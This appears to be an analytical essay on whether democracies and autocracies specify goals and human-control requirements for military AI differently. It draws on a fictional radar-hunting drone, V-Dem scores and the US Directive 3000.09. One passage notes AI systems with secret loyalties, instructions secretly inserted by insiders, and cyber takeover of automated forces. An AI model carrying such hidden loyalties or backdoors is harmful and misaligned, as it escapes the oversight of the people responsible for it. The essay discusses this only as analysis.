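# Does regime type shape how states specify goals for military AI?

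## What specifying a goal for military AI means, and how regimes can be compared

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance images, recommend targets, steer drones and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. People have to tell each of these systems what to achieve and what to avoid. They do this partly in software, where an engineer enters a list of target types, and partly in documents that no machine processes, such as laws, military manuals, purchase contracts and orders. Together, these instructions are the system's objective specification. Most of the public argument is about one part of it, the human-control requirement, which is a rule about which decisions a person must make, supervise or be able to stop.

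Regime type means how a state chooses and constrains its rulers, and the main contrast is between democracy and autocracy. Democracies may write tighter specifications than autocracies because their legislators, judges and journalists can look into what the military does. Testing this hypothesis requires a way to identify the goal in a state's documents and code, and a measure of regime type that isn't itself based on how tightly the state specifies such goals.

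### From a political aim to a software setting

General policies are too abstract to carry out directly, so officials translate them into narrower rules. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) traces this process for US weapons policy through requirements documents, targeting procedures and legal reviews. The process is easier to understand if we divide it into five layers and follow one weapon through them.

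The weapon is a fictional loitering munition, the Plover. A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy, a real one used as an example in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, could find and destroy radar emitters by the early 1990s.

The first layer is national policy and law. For example, a government that wants its aircraft to get past enemy air defences without losing pilots might approve a weapon that destroys air-defence radars. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, forbids aiming that weapon at civilians. National policy may add a standard for human control. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase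 with no fixed definition. In this layer, a human-control requirement can be a ban, a standard like the American one, or a duty to get senior officials' approval.

Staff officers then write the doctrine for how the force will fight with the Plover. Batteries will launch it ahead of an air raid, and only when reconnaissance has located a radar within the past hour. The doctrine also specifies who must carry out the requirement, and when. For example, a battalion commander might have to authorise the launch while a trained operator watches the video.

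Then the purchasing agency writes procurement requirements, which a supplier has to meet and a tester can measure. The Plover must recognise two models of radar, stay up for 90 minutes, hold a video link out to 40 kilometres, show the operator an image and wait for confirmation, and break off a dive within two seconds of an abort command. The link costs money, and an enemy can jam it. If the agency drops the link from the requirements, no later order can restore the operator's confirmation, because the drone will have no way to receive it. Most of the other choices are easier to reverse.

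Rules of engagement and mission orders set when, where and against whom the force may use the weapon. Tonight's order for the Plover allows attacks within a 12-by-8-kilometre box from 02:00 to 03:30, but never within 500 metres of the hospital. The operator must confirm every strike "unless the link fails", so heavy jamming could remove the confirmation requirement entirely.

Finally, the crew loads the software settings, which include the target classes, the search area, the time window, a confidence threshold, the abort function, and an instruction to keep searching, attack anyway, or crash in an empty field if the link is lost.

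The confidence threshold expresses the goal as a number. The Plover's classifier gives every object a score between 0 and 1, and the drone attacks only what scores above the threshold. If the box holds 5 enemy radars and 200 civilian lorries, a threshold of 0.90 passes 90% of the radars and 1% of the lorries. That is 4.5 radars and 2 lorries on average, so about 31% of what the classifier marks for attack is civilian. A threshold of 0.97 passes 70% of the radars and 0.1% of the lorries, which lowers the civilian share to about 5% but leaves, on average, one more radar to shoot at the aircraft. With R radars, C civilian vehicles, a detection rate h and a false-alarm rate f, the civilian share is roughly fC / (hR + fC). If the box were in a desert with only ten lorries, the share at a threshold of 0.90 would be about 2%. The number of civilian vehicles in the area therefore matters as much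 as the quality of the classifier.

National policy rarely settles that trade-off. The Department of Defense speaks of reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. Lower-level test plans, orders and settings define the acceptable level numerically. A comparison of national policies alone would therefore miss the decisions made closest to the weapon.

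Firlej and Taeihagh sort the control that comes out of this process into two kinds. Control by design happens before the fight, through testing, training and legal review, and rests on trust that the system will behave predictably. "Finger on the button" control is a person's power to stop an engagement while it is going on. They found no specific guidance in the 2012 version of the US directive on how an operator should use that power. They also describe a weapon whose operator holds a veto but has very little time to use it, and ask whether anyone really controls it. American diplomats have similarly argued at UN talks that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the machine's recommendations exercises little judgment, if any. So a force can comply with a rule that "a human approves each strike" while adding almost no human control.

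### What counts as autonomous

The US definitions are a convenient starting point because they depend only on who selects the target. The table lists them alongside the "loop" phrases common in academic and public debate. A machine with a person "in the loop" uses force only on a human command, while a machine with a person "on the loop" can act by itself, though the person can override it.

| Category | Who selects the target | The Plover in that form | Nearest phrase |
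|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | An operator, who picks individual targets or a specific target group | The operator marks one radar on the screen and the Plover homes in on it | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The weapon, while an operator can step in and end the engagement | The Plover picks a radar and dives unless the operator aborts | On the loop |
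| Autonomous weapon system without supervision | The weapon, once activated, with no further action by an operator | The Plover searches the box with no link home | Out of the loop |
| Decision-support system | A person, from targets that software finds, ranks or recommends | Software at headquarters lists likely radars and an officer approves one | In the loop, at least formally |

The match is rough, because the Department of Defense counts the operator-supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon and its directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop". A state that promises to keep humans "in the loop" may or may not mean the same thing as a state that promises "appropriate levels of human judgment".

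The boundary between the first and third rows depends on what a "specific target group" is. The Department of Defense defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of tank. A Plover sent after the three radars that reconnaissance photographed this morning is semi-autonomous, but the same drone sent after any radar of that model in the box is autonomous. Just Security raises a case in between, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the individual tanks.

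The hardware doesn't settle the category either. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. The Turkish Kargu-2 raises the opposite problem, because it may have been used with less human control than its maker, STM, describes. STM says a human operator fully performs the strikes, while a UN report on the war in Libya described use without a data connection. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which STM disputes. Both cases are reasons to check whether a claim about autonomy is based on marketing, operating procedures or battlefield use.

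Decision-support systems are even harder to classify. The US directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that just recommends targets can fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating software as a weapon system once it can select targets and direct force without further human intervention. The argument is strong, because if headquarters software picks the radar and a tired officer clicks "approve" 80 times a night, the Plover's semi-autonomous label reveals very little about who chose the target.

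### How to measure a regime

The most detailed measure of regime type comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), an international research project. Country experts, typically five or more for each item, rate features such as media censorship or the legislature's power to investigate the executive. A statistical model combines the ratings into indices from 0 to 1 with stated margins of uncertainty. The Liberal Democracy Index, the most relevant one here, measures the quality of elections as well as checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law.

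*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also sorts countries into four categories. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them but falls short on freedom of expression, freedom of association or fair voting. An electoral democracy meets those standards, and a liberal democracy also has equality before the law and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. For 2025, the report classifies the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel as electoral democracies, though all three are close enough to the upper boundary that they might be liberal democracies. It classifies Russia, Ukraine, India and Türkiye as electoral autocracies and China as a closed autocracy.

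That list is a reason not to treat the war between Russia and Ukraine as simply a contest between autocracy and democracy. But the categories are coarse. In a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints arbitrary, because the categories divide continuous scores and can group quite dissimilar countries together.

Scores also change over time, so each document needs the score for the year it was written. According to V-Dem, the United States fell from 0.75 on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 score. The Pentagon issued its current directive text in January 2023, when the country still counted as a liberal democracy. President Trump's order to rewrite it, which Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates to June 5, 2026,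 came after the downgrade. Comparing the current text with the rewritten one would be a poor test of the effect of regime type, because the governing party and the technology changed over the same years.

The American decline also shows why "democracy" is too coarse a word for this subject. Nord and colleagues found that the electoral components were stable in 2025 while legislative constraints on the executive lost a third of their value. The rule of law can therefore weaken while elections hold steady. Civilian control of the army is separate from both. Soldiers who stage a coup end it, as happened in several states of the Sahel, while China has no competitive elections, yet its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, answer to the Communist Party. Each of the three could shape a weapon's specification in a different way. Voters may punish a government for a massacre, and a court may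 enforce a rule against the ministry that wrote it. A ruling party that wants firm control of its generals has a reason, unrelated to sparing civilians, to insist that a person authorise every launch.

### Six questions for every text

National texts differ in length, genre and candour. The same six questions, put to each of them, make the answers comparable:

1. Which human role appears in the text? A commander who authorises a launch knows different things from an operator who confirms a strike.
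2. At which stage does that person act: design, approval, launch, target selection, or the last seconds of the dive?
3. Does the wording bind anyone, or does it express a hope? Waivers and exceptions count as part of the wording.
4. What limits apply to targets, place and time?
5. Who tests the system, and who approves it?
6. Who outside the armed forces can read, change or enforce the rule?

"Humans will always remain responsible for the use of force" is an invented example of a familiar kind of statement. It sounds strict, but it identifies no role more specific than "humans" and no stage, and it includes no limits, test or means of enforcement. The Plover's mission order specifies the role, stage, limits and test exactly.

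Democracies will do better on the sixth question almost by definition, because V-Dem's measure of liberal democracy includes legislative and judicial checks. A difference between regimes on the first five questions would be more informative.

### What else could explain a difference

If democracies do turn out to write tighter requirements, the reason might be military capability rather than regime type. A state that cannot build a Plover gives up nothing by renouncing it, while a state with dozens of such programmes needs detailed rules just to manage them.

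War is another possible explanation. Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and jamming cuts it, so any army under fire has a motive to let drones complete their attacks autonomously. According to CSIS, Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, and Russia's, Glaz/Groza, both grew out of the demands of front-line units. CSIS also attributes Russia's progress on an autonomous drone, the V2U, to freedom from Western ethical and regulatory limits, but offers no way to separate the effect of that freedom from the effect of jamming. V-Dem puts both countries in the same regime category, so either regime type or war could explain the similarity between Delta and Glaz/Groza.

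Allies borrow each other's standards so that their forces can work together. Many of the democracies with published rules are allies of the United States, so their common wording may be an effect of the alliance. Legal tradition can also produce common wording. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to carry out a weapons review, a legal check before a new weapon enters use. The United States never joined the protocol but, as Firlej and Taeihagh note, runs a national review, so neither treaty membership nor regime type alone explains which states review weapons.

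Secrecy distorts the evidence. Even the US military classifies some of its rules of engagement, and a government with no duty to publish may have strict launch orders that no outsider has seen. Autocracies can therefore appear to have fewer rules than they do, and a count of published documents would measure openness more than restraint. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing doctrines with doctrines and tenders with tenders, and by using physical evidence where it exists. If investigators recover a drone with no radio receiver, they know that nobody could have confirmed its strike after launch, even if the manual required it.

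## Why regime type might matter, and why it might not

Most of the theory comes from two older bodies of research. Scholars of the democratic peace study how elections and individual rights change the way a state fights, and scholars of coups study how rulers stop their own armies from removing them. Neither group started with AI in mind, so every argument needs extra steps, some of them shaky, to connect how rulers hold office to what a weapon may attack.

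### Civilian deaths and the voters at home

Democracies are usually expected to exercise tighter control because elected leaders lose votes when reports of civilian deaths reduce support for a war. Ministers who foresee this will ask for stricter rules beforehand. Bales and Mutschler (2025), in *A New Autocratic Way of War?*, apply this reasoning to precision weapons in general. In their later essay, *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, they expect the restraint to appear in rules of engagement, legal review and measures to limit civilian harm. An autocrat can hide the deaths or justify them through state media, and so has less reason to accept the military disadvantages of restraint.

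Their main case is the air war that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates fought in Yemen. The two countries launched over 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022, and more than a third hit civilian sites such as farms, markets and hospitals. Civilian targeting fell for a time after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi brought international scrutiny, then rose again when UN monitoring weakened. In Syria, the same air forces flew under American operational control, with American intelligence and targeting rules, and kept more closely to military targets.

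Bales and Mutschler credit the democracy leading the coalition. The comparison holds the two home regimes constant, but the enemy, the intelligence and the rules also changed. It also suggests that an autocracy's pilots can work under strict rules when an ally the autocracy depends on insists on them, which fits the alliance explanation at least as well as the regime-type one.

Israel's war in Gaza is a hard case for the argument that democracy restrains civilian harm. Proponents answer that checks on the executive have weakened in Israel, which may help explain why civilian harm became less of a political constraint. They may be right, but this answer makes the argument hard to refute, because most democracies that kill many civilians will show some erosion. A fairer test would score each country's democracy before the war starts.

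Voters who punish civilian deaths give a minister a reason to want fewer mistakes, but a better classifier might reduce mistakes as well as an attentive operator would. To require human control, the minister must also believe that people catch errors machines miss, or that the public forgives a soldier's mistake more readily than a machine's, which surveys can test. Accountability to voters is therefore a stronger reason to expect strict target limits and demanding tests than to expect a human-control requirement.

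### Soldiers' deaths and the appeal of machines

Elected leaders also suffer politically when their own soldiers die. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who have to fight a war, and pay for it, will be very cautious about starting one. Sauer and Schörnig (2012) conclude from this in *Killer drones and democratic warfare* that if the caution comes from the burdens of war, a weapon that removes those burdens will also remove some of the caution.

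Sauer and Schörnig's argument depends on the kind of war. Publics tolerate heavy losses when national survival is at stake, but only much lighter ones in wars of choice, such as humanitarian interventions. A government that loses soldiers in a war of choice without visible progress may have to stop before achieving anything. To avoid such losses, it can hire contractors, or bomb from the air while local allies fight on the ground, but Sauer and Schörnig think the preferred solution is to replace soldiers with technology. Drones looked ideal because they seemed to save money and spare both soldiers and foreign civilians. By their count, 24 of the 34 countries with medium or heavy drones in 2011 were democracies, although wealth could explain much of that.

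Sparing soldiers can also weaken the checks that accountability relies on. During the 2011 Libya campaign, White House lawyers argued that the president did not need authorisation from Congress under the War Powers Act, partly because no American ground troops were involved. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues more generally that leaders will use force more often if they no longer have to mobilise political support first. He adds that losing robots reveals little about how much a country is willing to suffer, so fights between machines are less likely to settle a dispute, and both sides become more tempted to hurt civilians. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, likewise argue that weapons using machine learning make war politically easier by putting fewer soldiers at risk.

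None of this requires autonomy, since a remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger. Sauer and Schörnig explain the move to autonomy by the need for speed. Operators who once flew a single aircraft now supervise several, and when machines react faster than people can, a force that waits for its operators is at a disadvantage. But that pressure comes from the enemy, so it would apply equally to an autocracy.

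### How the two pressures move a threshold

A small model shows how the democratic pressures work against each other. Suppose a correct strike is worth V to a government, a wrongful one costs it L, holding fire is worth nothing, and the target is valid with probability p. Striking then pays on average when

pV − (1 − p)L > 0, which rearranges to p > L / (L + V).

In an illustrative case where V and L are both 1, the government should strike whenever the target is more likely valid than not, so the threshold is 0.5. If voters punish wrongful strikes and L rises to 9, the threshold rises to 9/10, or 0.9. But if the same strike also protects the government's own troops, adding 8 to V, the threshold falls back to 9/18, or 0.5. An observer who saw only the final threshold could not distinguish this government from one that cared about neither its voters nor its troops.

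With the classifier on the Plover, the fictional radar-hunting drone, set at 0.90, about 69% of the objects it marked in the busy search box were radars. A government that couldn't change that setting would use the drone if its threshold were 0.5 and reject it if its threshold were 0.9. At the stricter setting of 0.97, about 95% of the marked objects were radars, so the drone would meet both thresholds.

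Real governments publish standards of this kind, though rarely as numbers. In 2013, President Obama announced that drone strikes outside declared war zones would require "near certainty" of no civilian casualties. If near certainty means a 95% chance that a strike harms no civilian, the rule treats a harmful strike as 19 times as bad as a clean one is good. *Double Standards* (2021), a statistical study of US strikes in Pakistan, finds an abrupt change in civilian casualties about two years before the announcement, so the rule may have described a change in practice that had already happened.

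Protecting troops doesn't always lower the threshold. Sauer and Schörnig point out that a drone can wait for hours or fly low for a better look, whereas NATO pilots over the former Yugoslavia lost accuracy because they had to stay high to avoid anti-aircraft fire. The extra 8 should be counted only when hesitation would expose someone, for example when the radar is guiding missiles towards a crewed aircraft.

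Which pressure is stronger is an empirical question, and the historical record doesn't reflect well on democracies. *Restraint or Propellant?*, which covers interstate wars from 1900 to 2003, found democracies significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants. They also killed more civilians in wars of attrition. Few wars reach such totals, so the result probably depends heavily on a handful of cases, and none of them is evidence about AI targeting. Still, it agrees with research that Sauer and Schörnig cite, in which democracies stay restrained only while victory and low casualties among their own troops seem assured. In the model, V grows as a war becomes more desperate.

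### Rulers who fear their officers

Many autocrats have more to fear from their own generals than from voters. Sudduth's *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* reviews research on leaders who face threats from both inside and outside the regime. Their precautions, called coup-proofing, typically include promoting officers for loyalty, splitting the armed forces into rival units that watch each other, and stopping commanders from moving troops without permission. An army organised this way is often worse at fighting.

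This distrust can lead to opposite designs for military AI. One ruler might insist that a person approve every launch, because a rebellious colonel could use a battery that can fire without that approval. China's army, with its strict party control, is the obvious place to look for such a requirement. It could read much like a democratic requirement, but the person would be checking who gave the order, to protect the regime, rather than what is in the target area, to protect civilians. For the Plover, protecting the regime would require a launch code from headquarters, while protecting civilians would require a video link and enough time to watch it.

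In "Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?", a 2016 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz warned that discussions centred on wealthy democracies could miss important trends in military robotics. In a 2018 article, he argued that nearly every type of regime has a motive to develop military AI. Democracies can use it to reduce the risk to their soldiers, and autocracies, which distrust their people, can use it to rely on fewer of them. He adds that rich countries with small populations or high wages, such as Australia and Canada, have a motive unrelated to regime type, because they struggle to recruit soldiers and can buy machines instead.

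*Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, Heather Roff's 2016 article in Duck of Minerva, uses selectorate theory to explain why an autocrat might want such weapons. On that theory, a leader survives by supplying money, status or other goods to a winning coalition, the group whose support is essential. Security forces in the coalition must be well rewarded because they can defect. Autonomous weapons linked to surveillance systems need no such rewards, and would let the leader intimidate coalition members instead of rewarding them. Roff concedes that institutions still need people and that terrorised populations may revolt, but replies that no ruler has yet had an instrument of repression that could not change sides. A reader's comment describes a nearer-term version, in which robots still need remote operators but a few armed loyalists can guard a roomful of unarmed operators.

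However, replacing officers with AI doesn't guarantee a ruler's control, because the ruler has to trust the engineers who wrote the software. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes AI systems that obey a single leader, but also systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that insiders could secretly insert instructions, and that a cyber-attacker could disable an automated force or take control of it.

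The choice between these designs probably depends on whom the ruler fears most, which V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index doesn't measure.

### Oversight behind two layers of secrecy

Accountability works only if voters, or people acting for them, can find out what the military has done, and the legal scholar Ashley Deeks doubts that they can. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes US national security decisions as one black box, because the executive classifies so much, Congress has few expert staff, and courts largely defer. AI is a second box inside it, because users and even programmers often can't see why a system recommended what it did. An overseer who sees the classified file may still be unable to tell whether the tool was lawful, how good its advice was, or who was to blame for an error. Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book on the subject, identifies this combination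 of opaque AI and official secrecy as its central thesis.

In the threshold model, secrecy lowers L. Suppose the government loses 9 if a wrongful strike becomes public and nothing if it doesn't, and one in five wrongful strikes becomes public. The expected loss is 1.8, and with V at 1 the threshold drops from 0.9 to about 0.64, which is low enough for the loosely set Plover to attack.

Even if a confidence threshold stays classified for decades, survivors can film a bombed house within minutes, so a minister who expects to be blamed for the bombing has a reason to tighten the threshold. Deeks also looks beyond Congress for checks, to allied governments, technology companies and whistleblowers, and she proposes a statute for high-risk national security AI modelled on the covert action statute. If such measures would help, secrecy reduces the difference between regimes but doesn't eliminate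 it, and reduces it more in some democracies than in others.

### Rivals, suppliers and convergence

Military competition could produce similar weapons under any type of regime. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the pace of war might eventually exceed what people can manage, perhaps after several decades. Some Chinese scholars call this prospect a "battlefield singularity". If it happens, a state that keeps human operators in the loop would lose to one that doesn't. Militaries have long automated weapons for speed. Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. One example is the US Phalanx, which defends against incoming missiles and shells that leave almost no time for a human decision.

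Copying is harder than this suggests. In his 2018 article, Horowitz notes that the theorist Kenneth Waltz expected militaries to copy each other's technology quickly, but later research found a messier process. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy was committed to battleships and at first used the planes mostly to spot for the battleships' guns. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Software can spread more easily once someone has trained it, but it is hard to observe. Horowitz notes that a remotely piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous version would look the same from outside. A rival can therefore copy the aircraft without learning its target list or its threshold, and competition might leave two states with near-identical drones and different specifications.

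Private firms write much of this software, which creates a problem that elections don't solve. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a government wants its suppliers to be both highly skilled and obedient, but can't maximise both. "Control" here means the state's power over firms, not an operator's power over a weapon. Rapid technological change makes the firms' skills more valuable and favours looser control, while strong rivalry with another power favours tighter control.

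They trace four phases in US policy on autonomous weapons:

- In the 1990s, with both pressures moderate, the government built up capacity together with firms and universities.
- From the 2000s to the mid-2010s, technology moved fast while rivalry stayed moderate, and the government mostly let industry regulate itself.
- In the mid to late 2010s, rivalry with China grew and technological change slowed, so the Pentagon tried to build more expertise in-house. The US had outspent China on defence about seven times over in 2010, and by 2015 the ratio was 3.7.
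- In the early 2020s, both pressures were strong, and the government bought heavily from firms under stricter rules and oversight.

Party politics doesn't explain this sequence well. The hands-off approach continued from George W. Bush to Barack Obama, and centralisation began under Obama and peaked under Donald Trump. Regime type can't explain the shifts either, because the United States was a democracy in all four phases. It could still explain a constant difference between American and Chinese rules, which a study of one country can't detect. Johansen and Kruck expect China to face the same trade-off but have not tested this.

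The dating is also less precise than it looks in the list. They place the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons in the third phase, but its first version came out in 2012, when, by their own account, soft regulation still prevailed.

### What each argument predicts

Several of the arguments predict the same policies. A rule that a person must approve each strike could come from either accountability or fear of coups, and heavy spending on autonomous drones could come from casualty aversion, distrust of officers or competition. The details of a rule, such as what the approving person has to check, are better evidence of which argument is right than the rule's existence is.

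| Argument | Written rules | Procurement | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leaders pay for civilian deaths | Democracies set stricter target limits and tests and, less certainly, require human approval | Democracies pay for video links, abort functions and high confidence thresholds | Democracies harm fewer civilians in comparable strikes and tighten practice after scandals |
| Elected leaders pay for their own soldiers' deaths | Democracies keep exceptions for protecting troops | Democracies buy uncrewed systems early, and autonomy where links or reaction times fail | Democracies use force more readily in wars of choice and accept weaker evidence when troops are in danger |
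| Autocrats distrust officers and keep people under central control | Autocracies reserve launch authority for the leadership or party | Autocracies demand launch codes, central links and remote shutdown | Units wait for permission, with no special care for civilians |
| Autocrats distrust officers and replace them | Autocracies set few limits on internal use | Autocracies buy autonomous systems for guard and police forces | Rulers deploy machines against protesters or mutinous units |
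| Secrecy weakens oversight | Democracies publish general principles and classify the details | Outsiders have little influence on requirements | Practice departs from public rules, and regimes behave more alike |
| Competition pushes states together | All regimes loosen rules as rivals advance | Rivals buy similar systems, above all for fast defensive tasks | States under similar threats delegate similar decisions to machines |
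| Governments trade control for private expertise | Rules for suppliers change with technology and rivalry, even when the regime does not | Governments alternate between partnership, in-house work and strict contracts | No direct prediction |

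## Published rules in the United States and other democracies

In November 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a formal policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. It is an internal Pentagon order signed by the deputy secretary of defense. Congress never voted on it, though Arms Control Today reported in July 2026 that a Senate panel had approved its own rules. The directive sets out a procedure with required tests and official approvals, whereas most other democracies have published principles, position papers or expert advice.

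### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The current version of the directive, from January 2023, applies only to Department of Defense organisations, so it would not cover an armed drone belonging to the CIA. Within the department, it covers weapons from design to use and applies to both lethal and non-lethal force.

The directive excludes cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, mines, unexploded ordnance and any autonomous system that isn't a weapon. Most of these exclusions are unsurprising. An unguided bomb, for example, doesn't select targets. The exclusion of mines is more surprising, because a buried mine detonates when someone steps on it, without further action by an operator. That comes close to the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, but separate US policies govern mines.

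The exclusion of systems that aren't weapons matters most for AI, because it can leave out software that only recommends targets. Just Security describes a newer case, in which AI agents plan and test multi-step actions and propose options to a commander. The company Scale AI calls this "agentic warfare". It isn't clear where such agents would fit in the Pentagon's categories. Rules for targeting software are more likely to be in the joint targeting doctrine, which guides staffs in developing and approving targets. Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon revised that doctrine in 2026.

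### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement covers what the design allows and does not oblige anyone to approve each strike. The judgment can come from a commander who orders the launch as well as from an operator who watches the video. A separate clause requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

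Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic have criticised the standard in both versions of the directive for being undefined and weaker than meaningful human control. In a 2016 statement described by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness is deliberate because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

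The reply has some merit. A ship's gun defending against a missile has seconds to fire, usually over open water, while a drone like the fictional Plover may circle above a town for an hour. A fixed rule that suited one would be wrong for the other. But the department could have published different levels for different classes of weapon, and it hasn't, so an outsider can't show that a particular weapon fails the standard. Switching to "meaningful human control" wouldn't fix this by itself, because that phrase is about as ambiguous.

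Other clauses are firmer. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Suppose the Plover's order covers a 12-by-8-kilometre area until 03:30 and the drone has found no radar by then. An operator can give it more time if the link is working, but otherwise it must stop. The department leaves the limits to the commander, who could legitimately set an area of 100 by 100 kilometres and allow a whole night.

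The directive also incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The department allows officials to approve drones that have no link to an operator, although these are hard to reconcile with this principle because only their own software could deactivate them after launch.

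### Testing without a published pass mark

Weapons must go through realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and retest after changes to the system. If a weapon uses AI, they must also check that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

Fast reprogramming lets engineers correct a mistake, such as a classifier that confuses a radar with a refrigerated lorry, but also add a new target type overnight. The department therefore requires a new senior review when the algorithms, missions, environments or targets "substantially differ" from what officials approved. It doesn't define "substantially", so whether an update is reviewed depends largely on who decides if it is minor.

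The directive sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum rate of wrongful attacks. Instead, the department makes its under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI. This is correct, but the 2023 text does impose a general duty to test AI.

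Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that officials told the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, that their projects didn't always closely adhere to the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The watchdog's October 2026 report covered Pentagon projects that included weapons for target recognition. This is evidence against treating the published rules as a description of practice, but it also supports the accountability argument, because the public learned of the gap from an office that works for the legislature.

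### Two approvals and a waiver

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. For most projects, formal development starts after the preliminary design review. Fielding means operational use, including of prototypes, but not tests, exercises or experiments.

Three officials must agree at each of the two reviews. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff serve on both, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The Senate must confirm all four officials, so legislators have some influence over who reviews weapons, but they have no say in the individual decisions.

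Before development, the three check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, limits attacks in time and place, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that testers have shown that trained people can exercise that judgment with the actual controls, that lawyers have finished their review, and that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures.

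The number of weapons these officials review depends on the exemptions. The table shows how the wording of the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense directive applies to the Plover and some other weapons.

| Weapon | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| The Plover, diving only on a radar that an operator has marked | Exempt | Exempt |
| The same Plover, choosing a new target by itself if the link fails | Senior review | Senior review |
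| The Plover, attacking any radar it finds | Senior review | Senior review |
| A drone that jams any radar it finds but can't destroy one | Exempt | Exempt |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | Exempt | Exempt |
| A supervised gun that fires at people attacking a base | Senior review | Senior review |
| A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a crewless boat | Senior review | Exempt |

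An exempt weapon still goes through testing, legal review and the ordinary purchasing process. A weapon that needs senior review isn't banned, even if it selects people as targets. When the 2023 version came out, Horowitz, who by then directed the Pentagon office that handles these reviews, told Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

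The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on both what a weapon can do and how the department intends to use it. A drone that could choose its own targets doesn't need the senior review if the department intends it only for targets that an operator has selected. Officials must document this decision, and commanders need approval to use the weapon autonomously later. Still, an exempt weapon may differ from a reviewed one only in a software setting and an instruction in its manual.

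The deputy secretary can also waive the review entirely in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any one of four senior officials. The one-sentence waiver clause sets no time limit, no test of urgency and no duty to tell anyone outside the department. Congress has taken an interest in these waivers. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

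The public doesn't know how often these procedures have led to approval. According to Just Security, the natural reading of the public information is that the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the department has never directly said so. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

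### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Observers immediately disagreed about the new version. The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged and attributed the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". But Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the department had designed the revision to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal.

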